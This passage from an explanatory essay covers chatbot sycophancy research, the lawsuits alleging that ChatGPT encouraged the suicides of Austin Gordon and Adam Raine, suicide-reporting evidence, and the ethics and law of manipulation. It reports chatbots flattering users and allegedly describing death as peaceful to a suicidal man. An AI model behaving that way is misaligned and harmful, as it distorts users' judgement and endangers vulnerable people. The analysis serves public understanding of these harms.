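For the man whose sister has gone silent, the evidence suggests that the main dangers are the chatbot's verdict in his favor and the absence of his sister's side of the story. A warm reply that asked whether he had tried to call her would probably do him less harm than a cold one that told him he was right.

### Sycophancy in newer models

OpenAI's withdrawal of its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 removed an extreme case but not the general tendency. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies, and every model gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. Sycophancy showed no clear trend after 2024. Even if the slight upward drift were real, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the version instructed to build people's confidence.

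Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found the same tendency in GPT-5.4-mini, a small and fairly recent model. Without special instructions, the model agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. This fell to 54.8% when the researchers told it to put accuracy before agreement. In another test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. Under this pressure, the model was accurate 59.6% of the time without special instructions and 81.9% of the time with instructions to be accurate. So a developer can reduce sycophancy a good deal with a paragraph of instructions.

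Users may like a more accurate model less. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss topics such as the four-day week with different versions of the model, and gave 198 others its feedback on emails they had written. People rated the more accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying. It was more likely than the ordinary version to reduce people's confidence in their opinions, but the versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their minds. The discussions had only about 50 people per version, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

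There is less evidence that people want more flattery than they already get. Naveed and Fain's participants did not rate the deliberately sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Cheng and colleagues' participants did prefer sycophantic replies, but the alternative was a chatbot that told them they were in the wrong. People seem to dislike criticism more than they want extra praise. That gives companies little reason to make chatbots more sycophantic, but some reason to leave them as they are.

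## Suicide: the ChatGPT cases and the rules for journalists

The second step of the argument about eloquence is that wording sometimes does serious harm. The most serious accusation against chatbots is that their words have led people to kill themselves. Bereaved families make this claim in lawsuits that no court has yet decided. Researchers have spent decades studying how newspaper reports of suicide affect readers, and public health bodies treat the wording of those reports as a danger separate from any method the reports describe.

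### Austin Gordon

In January 2026, Stephanie Gray sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death of her son Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado. *'Tell Everyone'* (Cole, 2026) recounts that Gordon started using ChatGPT in early 2023, mainly for silly stories and private jokes. In February 2024 he told it he loved it, to see how it would respond, and it replied that it appreciated him. By 2025 it was telling him it loved him too. According to the complaint, he and the chatbot had nicknames for each other, and it repeatedly called itself his digital father.

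Gordon was struggling after a long relationship ended. He was in therapy and taking medication, according to Courthouse News' *Mother says ChatGPT used son's favorite book to encourage his suicide*. Gray alleges that in October 2025 the chatbot, running on GPT-4o, reinterpreted his favourite childhood book as a farewell to life. She also alleges that it described the end of existence as peaceful and told him not to be afraid, although he had said he did not want to die. Police found him dead three days after that conversation ended.

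OpenAI called the death "a very tragic situation" and said it was reviewing the court filings, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*. The company added that it had continued to train ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations and guide people towards real-world help.

If the allegations are accurate, this is close to a pure case of harm without dangerous information. They mainly concern how the chatbot spoke about death, so a filter for suicide methods would have found little to remove. The chatbot also gave a new meaning to a book he had known since childhood, without needing to add any facts to it.

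Gordon's case is less clearly one of harm by wording. Telling him plainly that death is peaceful and not to be feared would have endorsed the same choice, and in the experiments on quarrels a plain endorsement accounted for nearly all the measured harm. Still, people can recognise and reject a plain recommendation to die. Gordon knew that another family was suing OpenAI over a suicide, and according to his mother he worried that ChatGPT was manipulating him. A man who is wary of advice may be less wary of an interpretation of a book he loves. Nobody can test this by showing suicidal people both versions, so the effect of the wording in his case will remain a matter of judgment.

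### Adam Raine

The case Gordon knew about was that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died in the spring of 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their lawyers' press release, Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), alleges that ChatGPT "validated, encouraged and assisted" him and gave him detailed instructions in the last hours of his life. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the parents also allege ChatGPT isolated him from the people close to him.

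OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said that he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave instructions as well as encouragement, so their case is weaker evidence about the harm done by eloquence. If the allegations are true, the instructions may have been enough to change the outcome, and a filter for dangerous information should have blocked them. The encouragement may also have mattered, but there is no way to separate its effect from that of the instructions in this case.

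OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals also leaves open the question of wording, because a chatbot can give someone a crisis line's number and describe death as a relief in the same conversation. The figure shows how often the chatbot gave the right information, but judging the effect of the whole conversation requires reading the rest of it.

### Where the lawsuits stand

In February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge combined 12 cases, including both suits, into a single coordinated proceeding and paused them until a trial judge took over (*Order re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported the request to combine them, and Matthew Raine opposed it. The plaintiffs who made the request blame ChatGPT's human mannerisms, sycophancy, constant availability and memory of intimate details. Most of these concern how the chatbot converses, and none concerns information about suicide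 methods.

By July there were about two dozen suits, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that the litigation could last for years. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By the start of December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one of the newest, which like Gray's suit centres on the effect of conversation, a father alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to kill himself.

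Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, and their examples of harm include promoting suicide, assisting with it and failing to discourage it (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

Families have brought similar claims against Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, and against Google. Fortune (2026) reported in January that both companies were settling. Companies settle for many reasons, so a settlement doesn't show whether the chatbots caused the alleged harm.

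### Why a single case cannot show cause

If a conversation caused a death, the person would have lived longer without it, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the conversation. People in despair are also more likely both to talk to a chatbot about death and to die by suicide, so the conversation can precede the death without causing it. Gordon's separation and Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts may have led to both their conversations and their deaths in this way.

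According to the plaintiffs' petition, ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT had no effect and its users were typical of the population, about 9,500 of them would still die by suicide in a year, and some would have discussed it with the chatbot first. Even a long list of users who died is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT contributed to their deaths.

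The transcripts are better evidence, because they can show whether a person's plans changed after particular replies. According to the complaint, Gordon had a copy of the children's book with him when he died. If so, the conversation was probably on his mind, but it may have shaped how he carried out a decision he had already made. Lawyers also choose which passages to quote, and Gray's 59-page complaint covers years of conversation.

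The earlier troubles don't show that the chatbot was harmless either. Someone already close to suicide may be the person whom a few sentences could push toward an attempt or away from one. To find out how often that happens, researchers need to compare groups, and so far the largest body of such comparisons concerns the news.

### Two kinds of rule for journalists

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes guidance for journalists called *Preventing suicide: a resource for media professionals*, most recently updated in 2023. The WHO tells journalists to limit the information they report by not describing the method or giving details of the place. It also sets rules for presentation, telling them not to sensationalise or romanticise suicide, make it seem normal, or present it as a solution to problems.

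The WHO's guidelines for journalists include rules on how to present a suicide and rules on what information to give about the method. A journalist can follow one set while breaking the other. An obituary that describes a singer as finally at peace breaks the rule on presentation even if it names no method, while a dry police report that specifies the method breaks the rule on information. The argument about eloquence depends on the same distinction, which the WHO made before chatbots were in wide use.

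News reports about the chatbot cases can also break the rules on presentation. CBS News printed some of the lines about death that ChatGPT allegedly wrote to Gordon, though it also told readers where to find help, as the guidance advises. In the United States, anyone in a suicidal crisis can call or text the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline.

The WHO also warns journalists against reducing a suicide to a single cause. The warning applies to headlines about "suicide coach" chatbots as much as to those about exams or divorce.

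### What happens after the news reports a suicide

Researchers call the imitation of publicized suicides the Werther effect, after Goethe's novel. The best summary of the evidence is *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, which Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2020. They combined studies that compared the number of suicides after media reports with the number otherwise expected.

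| What the media reported | Change in suicides | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | +13% | +8% to +18% | 14 |
| A celebrity's method (deaths by the same method) | +30% | +18% to +44% | 11 |
| Suicide in general, for each extra article | +0.2% | −0.3% to +0.8% | 5 |

The studies of celebrities typically tracked deaths for about four weeks. Results varied widely between studies, and the researchers found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results may have been more likely to be published.

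A 13% increase in suicides adds very little to any one reader's risk. In four weeks, about 1.1 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide, so a 13% increase means one more death for roughly every 700,000 people. No experiment that measured average attitudes could detect an effect that small. Across the whole country, though, it would mean about 475 more deaths over the same period. Words can therefore cause serious harm even when their average effects are as weak as much of the research on persuasion finds.

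The same figures show why an effect on a population is weak evidence about a particular person. For every 113 suicides in such a month, about 100 would have happened anyway, and nobody can identify the other 13.

The 30% figure is the main evidence for the rule against naming methods. Most adults have already heard of the common methods, so reports that name one may do harm by drawing attention to it, which Bostrom would call an attention hazard, or by linking it to an admired person, rather than by giving readers new information.

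The rise in deaths by the same method probably does not account for the whole effect of celebrity reports. If a method usually accounts for a quarter of all suicides, a 30% rise in its use adds only 7.5% to the total. The remaining 5.5 points would have to be suicides by other methods. This calculation is rough because the two estimates come from different sets of studies, but it suggests that celebrity reports do some harm besides promoting a method. That harm could come from the news of the death itself, however a journalist words it.

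### Evidence about the wording of reports

There is less evidence about romantic language by itself. After the singer Kurt Cobain died by suicide in 1994, David Jobes and colleagues found no rise in suicides around Seattle, and calls to the local crisis line increased. Much of the coverage had praised his music while treating his death as a waste, and had told readers where to get help. But this is one case, and suicides might not have risen even with different coverage.

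A stronger example comes from Austria, where experts gave journalists guidelines in 1987 after dramatic coverage of suicides in one public setting. Newspapers then published fewer reports, with less detail and less drama. Gernot Sonneck and colleagues found that suicides and attempts there fell by more than 80% between the first and second halves of the year. Because the newspapers made these changes together, the fall shows that reporting mattered but not which change helped.

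Florian Arendt and colleagues came much closer to a fixed-facts comparison in *The role of language in suicide reporting* (2018). They gave German-speaking readers news reports that were identical except for the word for suicide, which was *Selbstmord* ("self-murder"), *Freitod* ("free death") or the neutral *Suizid*. Those who read *Freitod* expressed more support for suicide by people with incurable illnesses. Changing one noun affected readers' opinions about what other people may do, but such an opinion is very different from an intention to die.

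So public health has less direct evidence for the rule against romantic language than for the rule against naming methods, but it has good reason to keep both. Journalists lose almost nothing by not calling death a release, and ignoring the rule could lead to someone's death.

### Stories about coping

The Papageno effect, the reverse of the Werther effect, is named after the bird-catcher in Mozart's *The Magic Flute*, who is about to kill himself when three boys remind him of another way out of his trouble. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues proposed the name in 2010 after examining 497 articles in Austrian newspapers. Suicide rates tended to fall after articles about people who had thought of suicide but had coped without attempting it. This was only a correlation, and newspapers may print more hopeful stories when fewer people are in crisis.

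Randomised trials have since tested the idea, and Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined their results in *The Lancet Public Health* in 2022. Among people with some vulnerability to suicide, those who received a story of hope and recovery had less severe suicidal thoughts afterwards than those who received other material, a small effect of 0.22 standard deviations. There was too little evidence to tell whether the stories also made people more willing to seek help.

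These trials measured suicidal thoughts, mostly soon after people had read or watched the story. They also compared a hopeful story with unrelated material, so they cannot show whether a beautifully told story of recovery helps more than a clumsy one.

One study did measure deaths. In 2017 the American rapper Logic released a song titled with the phone number of the national suicide prevention line. Its narrator begins by wanting to die and ends by wanting to live. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2021) found that in the 34 days when the song received most public attention, the line received 9,915 (6.9%) more calls than expected, and there were 245 (5.5%) fewer suicides than expected. The true reduction in suicides could have been as small as 36 or as large as 453.

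The song supplied a useful fact, the number, and a moving performance that gave people a reason to use it. Public notices had supplied the number alone for years, so the performance probably mattered, though the song also had a celebrity's endorsement and an enormous audience.

### From newspapers to private conversations

Evidence about newspapers applies only partly to chatbots. The Werther effect is a template hazard in Bostrom's terms, because it depends on the example of a person who has died by suicide. Some readers admired that person and identify with them. The chatbot in Gordon's case, by contrast, allegedly spoke to one man about his own death. Research on imitation cannot measure how dangerous that is, because no famous person's death was involved.

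A private conversation could be more dangerous than an article for several reasons. A newspaper prints the same words for everyone, and nearly all its readers are in no danger, but people may seek out a chatbot because they are thinking of suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which came to more than a million people a week. An article also takes only a few minutes to read, whereas Gordon had been confiding in ChatGPT for months.

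A chatbot can also tailor its words to the person. Personal details added very little to persuasion in the political experiments, but those details were facts such as age or party. No experiment has tested how much a different kind of detail, such as the name of a favorite childhood book, adds when the subject is the person's own life.

But adapting to one person could also make a chatbot safer. Unlike a journalist, who never learns that a reader is in distress, a chatbot can notice, ask a question and change its tone in the next sentence. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, and 30 reported that it had stopped them from considering suicide. Their accounts have the same weakness as the lawsuits, since nobody knows what those students would have done without it.

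Estimating the overall effect would require comparing similar people with and without the chatbot, or people given different versions of it. Companies run the second kind of comparison whenever they release a new model to some users first. They could look for differences in later signs of crisis, but deaths are so rare, and companies so seldom learn of them, that even a serious effect might not appear.

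### What wording helps

Talking about suicide is not dangerous in itself. In a 2014 review, Tom Dazzi and colleagues examined studies in which researchers or clinicians had asked people about suicidal thoughts, and found none in which the questions significantly increased those thoughts. Asking someone directly and calmly can therefore do more good than changing the subject.

This complicates the remedies Gray has asked the court to order. Courthouse News reports that they include refusing questions about suicide and automatically ending any conversation that turns to it. Those rules would have cut off the conversation she describes, but they would also cut off someone who has finally admitted to suicidal thoughts when nobody else is awake. Her proposal to alert an emergency contact would at least involve another person, though some people might then hide what they feel.

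The guidance and the trials suggest a better approach. A chatbot can acknowledge pain without approving the plan. For instance, it can say that months of loneliness are hard to bear without describing death as rest. It can respond to the part of the person that wants to live, which Gordon's own messages allegedly showed. It can also mention that many people who feel this way later recover, and tell a true story of someone who did. It should not pretend to speak from experience, because it has no recovery of its own to describe.

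It also helps to make the next step small and specific. "Support is available" is accurate but easy to ignore, while "Would you call your sister now, or text 988 while we're talking?" gives a tired person something to do. Helping people plan when and how they would act was one of the more effective ways to get them to sign petitions, but nobody has tested whether it works as well for a person in crisis.

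## When moving people with words is wrong, in ethics and in law

Eloquence can't be wrong just because it moves people, since words that help someone through a bad night can be as moving as words that harm them. Most people would admire a daughter whose eulogy for her father leaves the whole chapel in tears. They would feel unsure about a charity that raises money by telling one true story about a hungry child. Their judgment of a prime minister who persuades a frightened country to go on fighting would depend on the war. If a man warmly and sincerely tells a friend that she should mortgage her house to open a bakery, and the bakery fails, they would wish he had kept quiet.

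Philosophers usually trace the wrong in moving people with words to *manipulation*, which they contrast with both rational persuasion and coercion. They disagree about what manipulation is.

### What makes influence manipulative

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that most real manipulation does not bypass reason, contrary to a popular idea. Subliminal advertising would bypass it if it worked, because a hidden message to drink Coke would change what people bought without their thinking about it. But someone who makes a friend feel guilty about refusing an invitation needs her to think about it. Widening the definition to cover every non-rational influence would include too much. A graphic picture of what smoking does may tell a smoker nothing new, and the question "How would you feel if someone did that to you?" appeals more to feeling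 than to fact, yet neither seems manipulative. It is plausible that suitable emotions are part of good reasoning, but this leaves open which appeals to emotion are manipulative.

Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulating people means trying to make their mental states fall short of certain ideals. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters most for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello in this sense by filling him with false beliefs and baseless jealousy. Philosophers who favor this approach disagree about whose standards count. For Noggle in 1996, the persuader had to regard the mental state as faulty, while Jason Hanna argues that it must really be faulty. Peer pressure is harder for this approach to explain, because a teenager who smokes to stop his friends jeering may believe nothing false. Noggle has since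 widened his account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of giving in against one's own better judgment.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. They imagine the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales staff to work late. If she argues that customers shop later in summer, or offers overtime pay, she is persuading them. If she threatens to sack them, she is coercing them, but the staff know what is happening and why they gave in. A manipulator interferes with how people make up their minds, so that afterwards they don't fully understand why they acted. Susser and colleagues think Noggle's account misses this hidden element. Friends who parade fine martinis in front of someone who shouldn't drink may give him a desire he has no good reason to have, but he can see what they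 are doing.

Their definition fits some effects of wording rather well. The readers who favoured tougher enforcement after reading that crime was a "beast" thought the statistics had convinced them.

But Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that plenty of manipulation happens in the open. In one of his examples, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She cancels the trip out of guilt, although his tactic may be obvious to her. Klenk also points out that if manipulation must stay hidden, it stops being manipulation when the victim notices it, and a victim who could have noticed seems partly to blame. Governments might then prefer to educate the public instead of restraining the manipulators. The hidden-influence view would also make Austin Gordon's reported worry that ChatGPT was manipulating him count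 as evidence that it wasn't, which would be strange.

In Klenk's own account, manipulation is careless influence. A person *M* aims to manipulate a person *S* if and only if

- *M* aims for *S* to do, think or feel something by means of some method, and
- *M* disregards whether the method reveals to *S* whatever reasons *S* may have for it.

The carelessness concerns the method, so a salesman who knows that a customer has excellent reasons to buy a car still manipulates her if he would have used the same sales pitch whether or not it revealed those reasons. Klenk doesn't define manipulation as wrong, and he suspects that it is often permissible, as when parents steer a small child who can't yet follow reasons.

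### The eulogy, the appeal, the speech and the friend

Defining manipulation as bypassing reason does not distinguish between the four opening examples. None is manipulative if bypassing reason means avoiding thought altogether, and all are if it means using any non-rational influence. Under the other accounts, whether an example is manipulative depends on facts about the speaker or the audience.

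| Example | Faulty mental state (Noggle, 1996) | Hidden influence | Careless influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eulogy | Manipulative if the daughter thinks her father deserved no such grief | Manipulative if mourners couldn't easily tell what was moving them | Manipulative if she would say anything that made them cry |
| Charity appeal | Manipulative if the charity thinks the story distracts donors from something more relevant | Manipulative if donors couldn't easily tell how the story affects them | Manipulative if the charity doesn't care whether the story shows a reason to give |
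| Wartime speech | Manipulative if the prime minister thinks the confidence is unfounded | Manipulative if he disguises what he is doing to his listeners | Manipulative if any rousing words would have done |
| Friend and bakery | Not manipulative, because he thinks her excitement suits her prospects | Probably not, because his enthusiasm is obvious | Not manipulative, because he wants her to see why the plan is good |

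The charity is the hardest case to judge. Its story is true, donors know they are reading an appeal for money, and a child's hunger is a real reason to help. But suppose the charity tested 40 stories and printed the one that raised the most, without considering what donors would learn from it about the famine. On Klenk's account this would be manipulative, whereas another charity could choose the same story because it was typical and manipulate nobody. That may be the right judgment of the people who run the charities, but because the leaflets would be identical, nobody could detect this kind of manipulation from the text alone.

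Every text has to be worded somehow, but that doesn't excuse choosing a tone because it will stop the reader from thinking. Some defenders of "nudges", subtle ways of steering people towards better choices, argue that because a surgeon must mention either survival or death first, choosing the more effective order can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

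Even clear manipulation may be justified. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and a friend plays on her feelings to stop her. Many philosophers would call this *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that the manipulation counts against the act but other considerations can outweigh it. On this view, the friend did right on balance, though it would have been better to find another way. Philosophers disagree about why manipulation counts against an act. Some think it undermines a person's autonomy, and others think it treats the person as a device to operate. Sophie Gibert argues that it is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because people constantly use mild forms of it to put one another at ease.

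### Can a model without clear intentions manipulate?

Most of these accounts assume a manipulator with aims and beliefs, and it is unclear whether a language model has either in the relevant sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests versions of a website's design and keeps the ones that hold people's attention. The algorithm could settle on features that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

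Requiring a conscious intention to manipulate would excuse the algorithm, but also many people. In an example from Kate Manne, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. She doesn't consciously mean to make them feel guilty, yet her gifts seem manipulative. Some philosophers say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. Others blame designers who took too little care to prevent such manipulation.

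Klenk's idea of carelessness fits chatbots better than most accounts of manipulation do. Training on human ratings rewards phrases that raters like, whether a phrase clarifies the reasons for a choice or merely flatters the rater. But "disregard" would be too strong a word for the whole process, since companies also reward correct answers. Klenk's definition also requires an aim, and the only clear aims may be the company's.

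*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines manipulative outputs by their content and likely effects, without reference to intention. An output is manipulative if it is likely to shape people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences, does so by misrepresenting information or by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts), and is likely to degrade their decision-making or their autonomy in making decisions. This is more useful than a definition based on intention to someone assessing a chatbot, but it leaves a good deal to judgment. Rhyme also exploits a mental shortcut, for example, so whether rhyming advice is manipulative depends on how much worse the reader's decision must become to count as degraded.

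### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish *process harm* from *outcome harm*. Process harm occurs when someone subverts another person's reasoning, whatever happens next. Outcome harm occurs when the resulting decision leaves that person or someone else worse off. A friend who manipulates a woman into staying away from her abuser causes process harm but, if all goes well, no outcome harm.

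Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. In this scheme, it does no process harm but can still do outcome harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of an AI system that uses good arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, after which the person develops an eating disorder. A carer may accept good advice about a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Counting calories may endanger someone who is already underweight, even if it helps others.

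Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, use the same distinction in Google DeepMind's experiments. They add that manipulation causes outcome harm only if it changes a belief or action and the change is bad for the person.

El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm, partly because people agree more readily that it is wrong and partly because outcomes vary so much from person to person. They also expect that protecting people's reasoning will prevent many bad outcomes, since people make worse choices when someone exploits their biases. This seems right, but protecting people's reasoning would not prevent the harm that honest eloquence can do.

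Their own examples of honest persuasion don't depend on style, because the allergy would be just as dangerous if the advice had been dull. But the bakery example could be changed so that style matters. Suppose the man first tells his friend that she could mortgage the house and open a shop, and she laughs it off. A week later he says, "Twenty years of other people's birthday cakes, and your name has never been over a door." She already knew that. He says it because he believes she would be happier, and he hides nothing. She signs the mortgage and eventually loses the house. If she would have kept laughing off the plain suggestion, his wording led her to sign.

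His remark doesn't fit neatly into either of El-Sayed and colleagues' categories. It contains no evidence that the bakery would succeed, so it is hardly rational persuasion, but it isn't false, and it is reasonable to have feelings about an unfulfilled ambition. Few people would call the remark manipulative if the bakery had thrived, though a critic who thinks it exploited her longing would have to.

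Another fair objection is that the advice was at fault, not the eloquence. The same sentence would have helped her greatly if the plan had been sound. Eloquence magnifies the effect of advice, good or bad, so honest eloquence isn't wrong in itself. But a persuasive person therefore has more reason than a dull one to check that he is right. The friend may have done wrong by never asking to see her accounts, even though he didn't manipulate her. We judge wartime leaders in much the same way. If an honest speech leads a young man to enlist and die, whether we blame the speaker depends largely on whether he had good grounds for asking.

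### Advocacy and instruction in American law

American courts have generally been more willing to hold people responsible for explaining how to do harm than for urging it. The main protection for advocacy comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. The Court held that the First Amendment lets a state punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if they aim to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed.

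Under this test, eloquence matters only if it makes immediate lawbreaking more likely or helps show that the speaker intended it. The First Amendment protects a magnificent speech in favour of revolution some day, but it may not protect a clumsy shout that sends a mob into a jail.

*Rice v. Paladin* concerned an instruction manual for contract killers. James Perry followed it in 1993 when he murdered a woman, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse. The boy's father had hired Perry because he wanted the $2 million that the boy had received in a legal settlement. The victims' families sued the manual's publisher, Paladin Enterprises. A trial court dismissed the case on First Amendment grounds, but a federal appeals court revived it.

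In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.*, Judge Luttig (1997) reasoned that detailed instructions can amount to aiding and abetting a crime, and that the imminence requirement applies to advocacy, not to assistance. He cited an earlier case in which a man who spoke at seminars against the tax laws could invoke the First Amendment for his general complaints about unfair taxes, but not for helping people prepare false returns.

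Paladin had made the families' case unusually strong by accepting, for the purposes of the motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. Luttig thought the First Amendment might protect a publisher who merely foresaw that someone could misuse its information. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case left his ruling in place. Paladin settled in 1999, so no jury decided whether it was liable.

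The manual also glamorised killing. Luttig wrote that its instructions had prepared Perry for the murders and that its "seductive adjurations" had steeled him to commit them. This is about as close as an American judge has come to describing harm by eloquence. But Luttig left open whether the encouragement alone could have made the publisher liable, and used it mainly as evidence of the publisher's intent. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hit Man Manual* explains the result through the distinction in *Brandenburg* between teaching in the abstract that violence is right and preparing people to commit it.

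### Two rulings on encouraging suicide

William Melchert-Dinkel posed online as a suicidal young nurse, won the trust of people who were thinking of suicide, and encouraged them to go through with it. Two of them died, Mark Drybrough in 2005 and Nadia Kajouji in 2008. Minnesota law made it a crime to advise, encourage or assist another person's suicide. In 2014, the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the ban on assisting but struck down the bans on advising and encouraging (*State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert–Dinkel*, FindLaw).

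The court rejected each of the prosecutors' arguments that the First Amendment did not protect his words at all. Suicide was legal in Minnesota, England and Canada, so his words were neither part of a crime nor incitement to "lawless action". He had lied, but gained no money or other material advantage, so the fraud exception didn't apply either.

The state could still restrict protected speech if its law was narrow enough and served a compelling interest, such as preserving life. The judges held that assisting means giving a particular person what they need for suicide, which can include instructions. But they found the ban on encouraging suicide too broad, because the dictionary defines "encourage" as to give "courage, confidence, or hope". The ban could have reached general discussions of suicide, and might have covered someone who told a dying friend that he respected her choice. Encouragement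 was also less directly connected with any death than assistance was.

The court's view of cause and effect is open to doubt. Drybrough already had instructions when he wrote in his last message that he wasn't ready and still hoped things might change. He died four days later. If the correspondence contributed to his death, the false sympathy and encouragement may have mattered as much as the instructions. *Suicide, Speech, and the Constitution* (Dorf on Law, 2014) concluded that the majority was wrong.

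One judge agreed with the majority about encouragement but thought assistance should require more than words. He feared the ruling could make it a crime to publish books about suicide. The majority replied that the law covered only speech aimed at a specific individual. That limit would protect a chatbot's maker less, because a chatbot ordinarily talks to one person at a time.

The distinction proved important later in the case. The trial court convicted Melchert-Dinkel again. In 2015 an appeals court upheld his conviction for assisting Drybrough, to whom he had given instructions, but overturned his conviction for attempting to assist Kajouji, who had followed her own plan.

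The conviction in *Commonwealth v. Carter* rested on verbal pressure. In 2014 Conrad Roy, 18, began a suicide attempt and then broke it off. His girlfriend, Michelle Carter, 17, told him by phone to go back, and he died. The main evidence for what she said was a text message she later sent to a friend. Massachusetts had no specific law against encouraging suicide, so prosecutors charged her with involuntary manslaughter. A judge convicted her in 2017, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. The US Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal.

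The Massachusetts court limited its ruling to reckless pressure that overcomes a person's will to live, and said it did not cover compassionate conversations with people who are dying. The ruling is much narrower than the Minnesota ban on encouragement, so the two decisions conflict less than they first appear to. Carter's words got their force from their timing and Roy's dependence on her, not from eloquence. Gordon's mother alleges something closer to soothing than to pressure, and her suit is civil, so different rules apply.

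### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Companies can use the First Amendment to defend a chatbot's words only if the amendment covers those words. This became an issue in court after Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, and both companies asked a federal court to dismiss the case, partly on free-speech grounds.

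Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. She accepted that Character.AI could defend its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that words produced by a language model are speech. She didn't hold that they are *not* speech either, and the case settled in early 2026 before the court decided the question.

Conway also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product, as long as her claims concerned defects in its design and not the ideas it expressed. Age checks are clearly part of the design. A chatbot's tender, intimate manner is harder to classify. A company may deliberately train the chatbot to have it, which makes it look like a product feature, but users encounter it only in the chatbot's words.

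### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates what companies may sell and use, and Article 5 bans certain practices outright. The ban on manipulation took effect in February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies when all of the following are true.

1. An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
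2. These aim to distort people's behaviour, or in fact distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

A companion ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also applies only when the harm is significant.

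Article 5's ban on manipulation requires both what El-Sayed and colleagues call process harm and what they call outcome harm. A chatbot that manipulates people into trivial or beneficial choices doesn't break the ban. A chatbot that honestly and movingly encourages a ruinous plan doesn't break it either, because it hasn't impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The bakery case would therefore fall outside Article 5 even if the friend had been a chatbot.

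The ban also covers techniques that merely have the effect of distorting behaviour, although the phrase "purposefully manipulative" suggests that somebody must have meant to manipulate. According to the Act's preamble, a company need not have intended the harm. This should make it harder for a developer to defend itself by arguing that its model has no intentions.

Akbulut and colleagues set a lower threshold than "significant harm" in their experiments because they could not ethically cause serious harm to participants. They also note that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. For example, a chatbot that made millions of people slightly less willing to apologise might do little damage to any one of them. The Act counts harm to groups, and its preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time, but regulators would still have to show that the total was significant.

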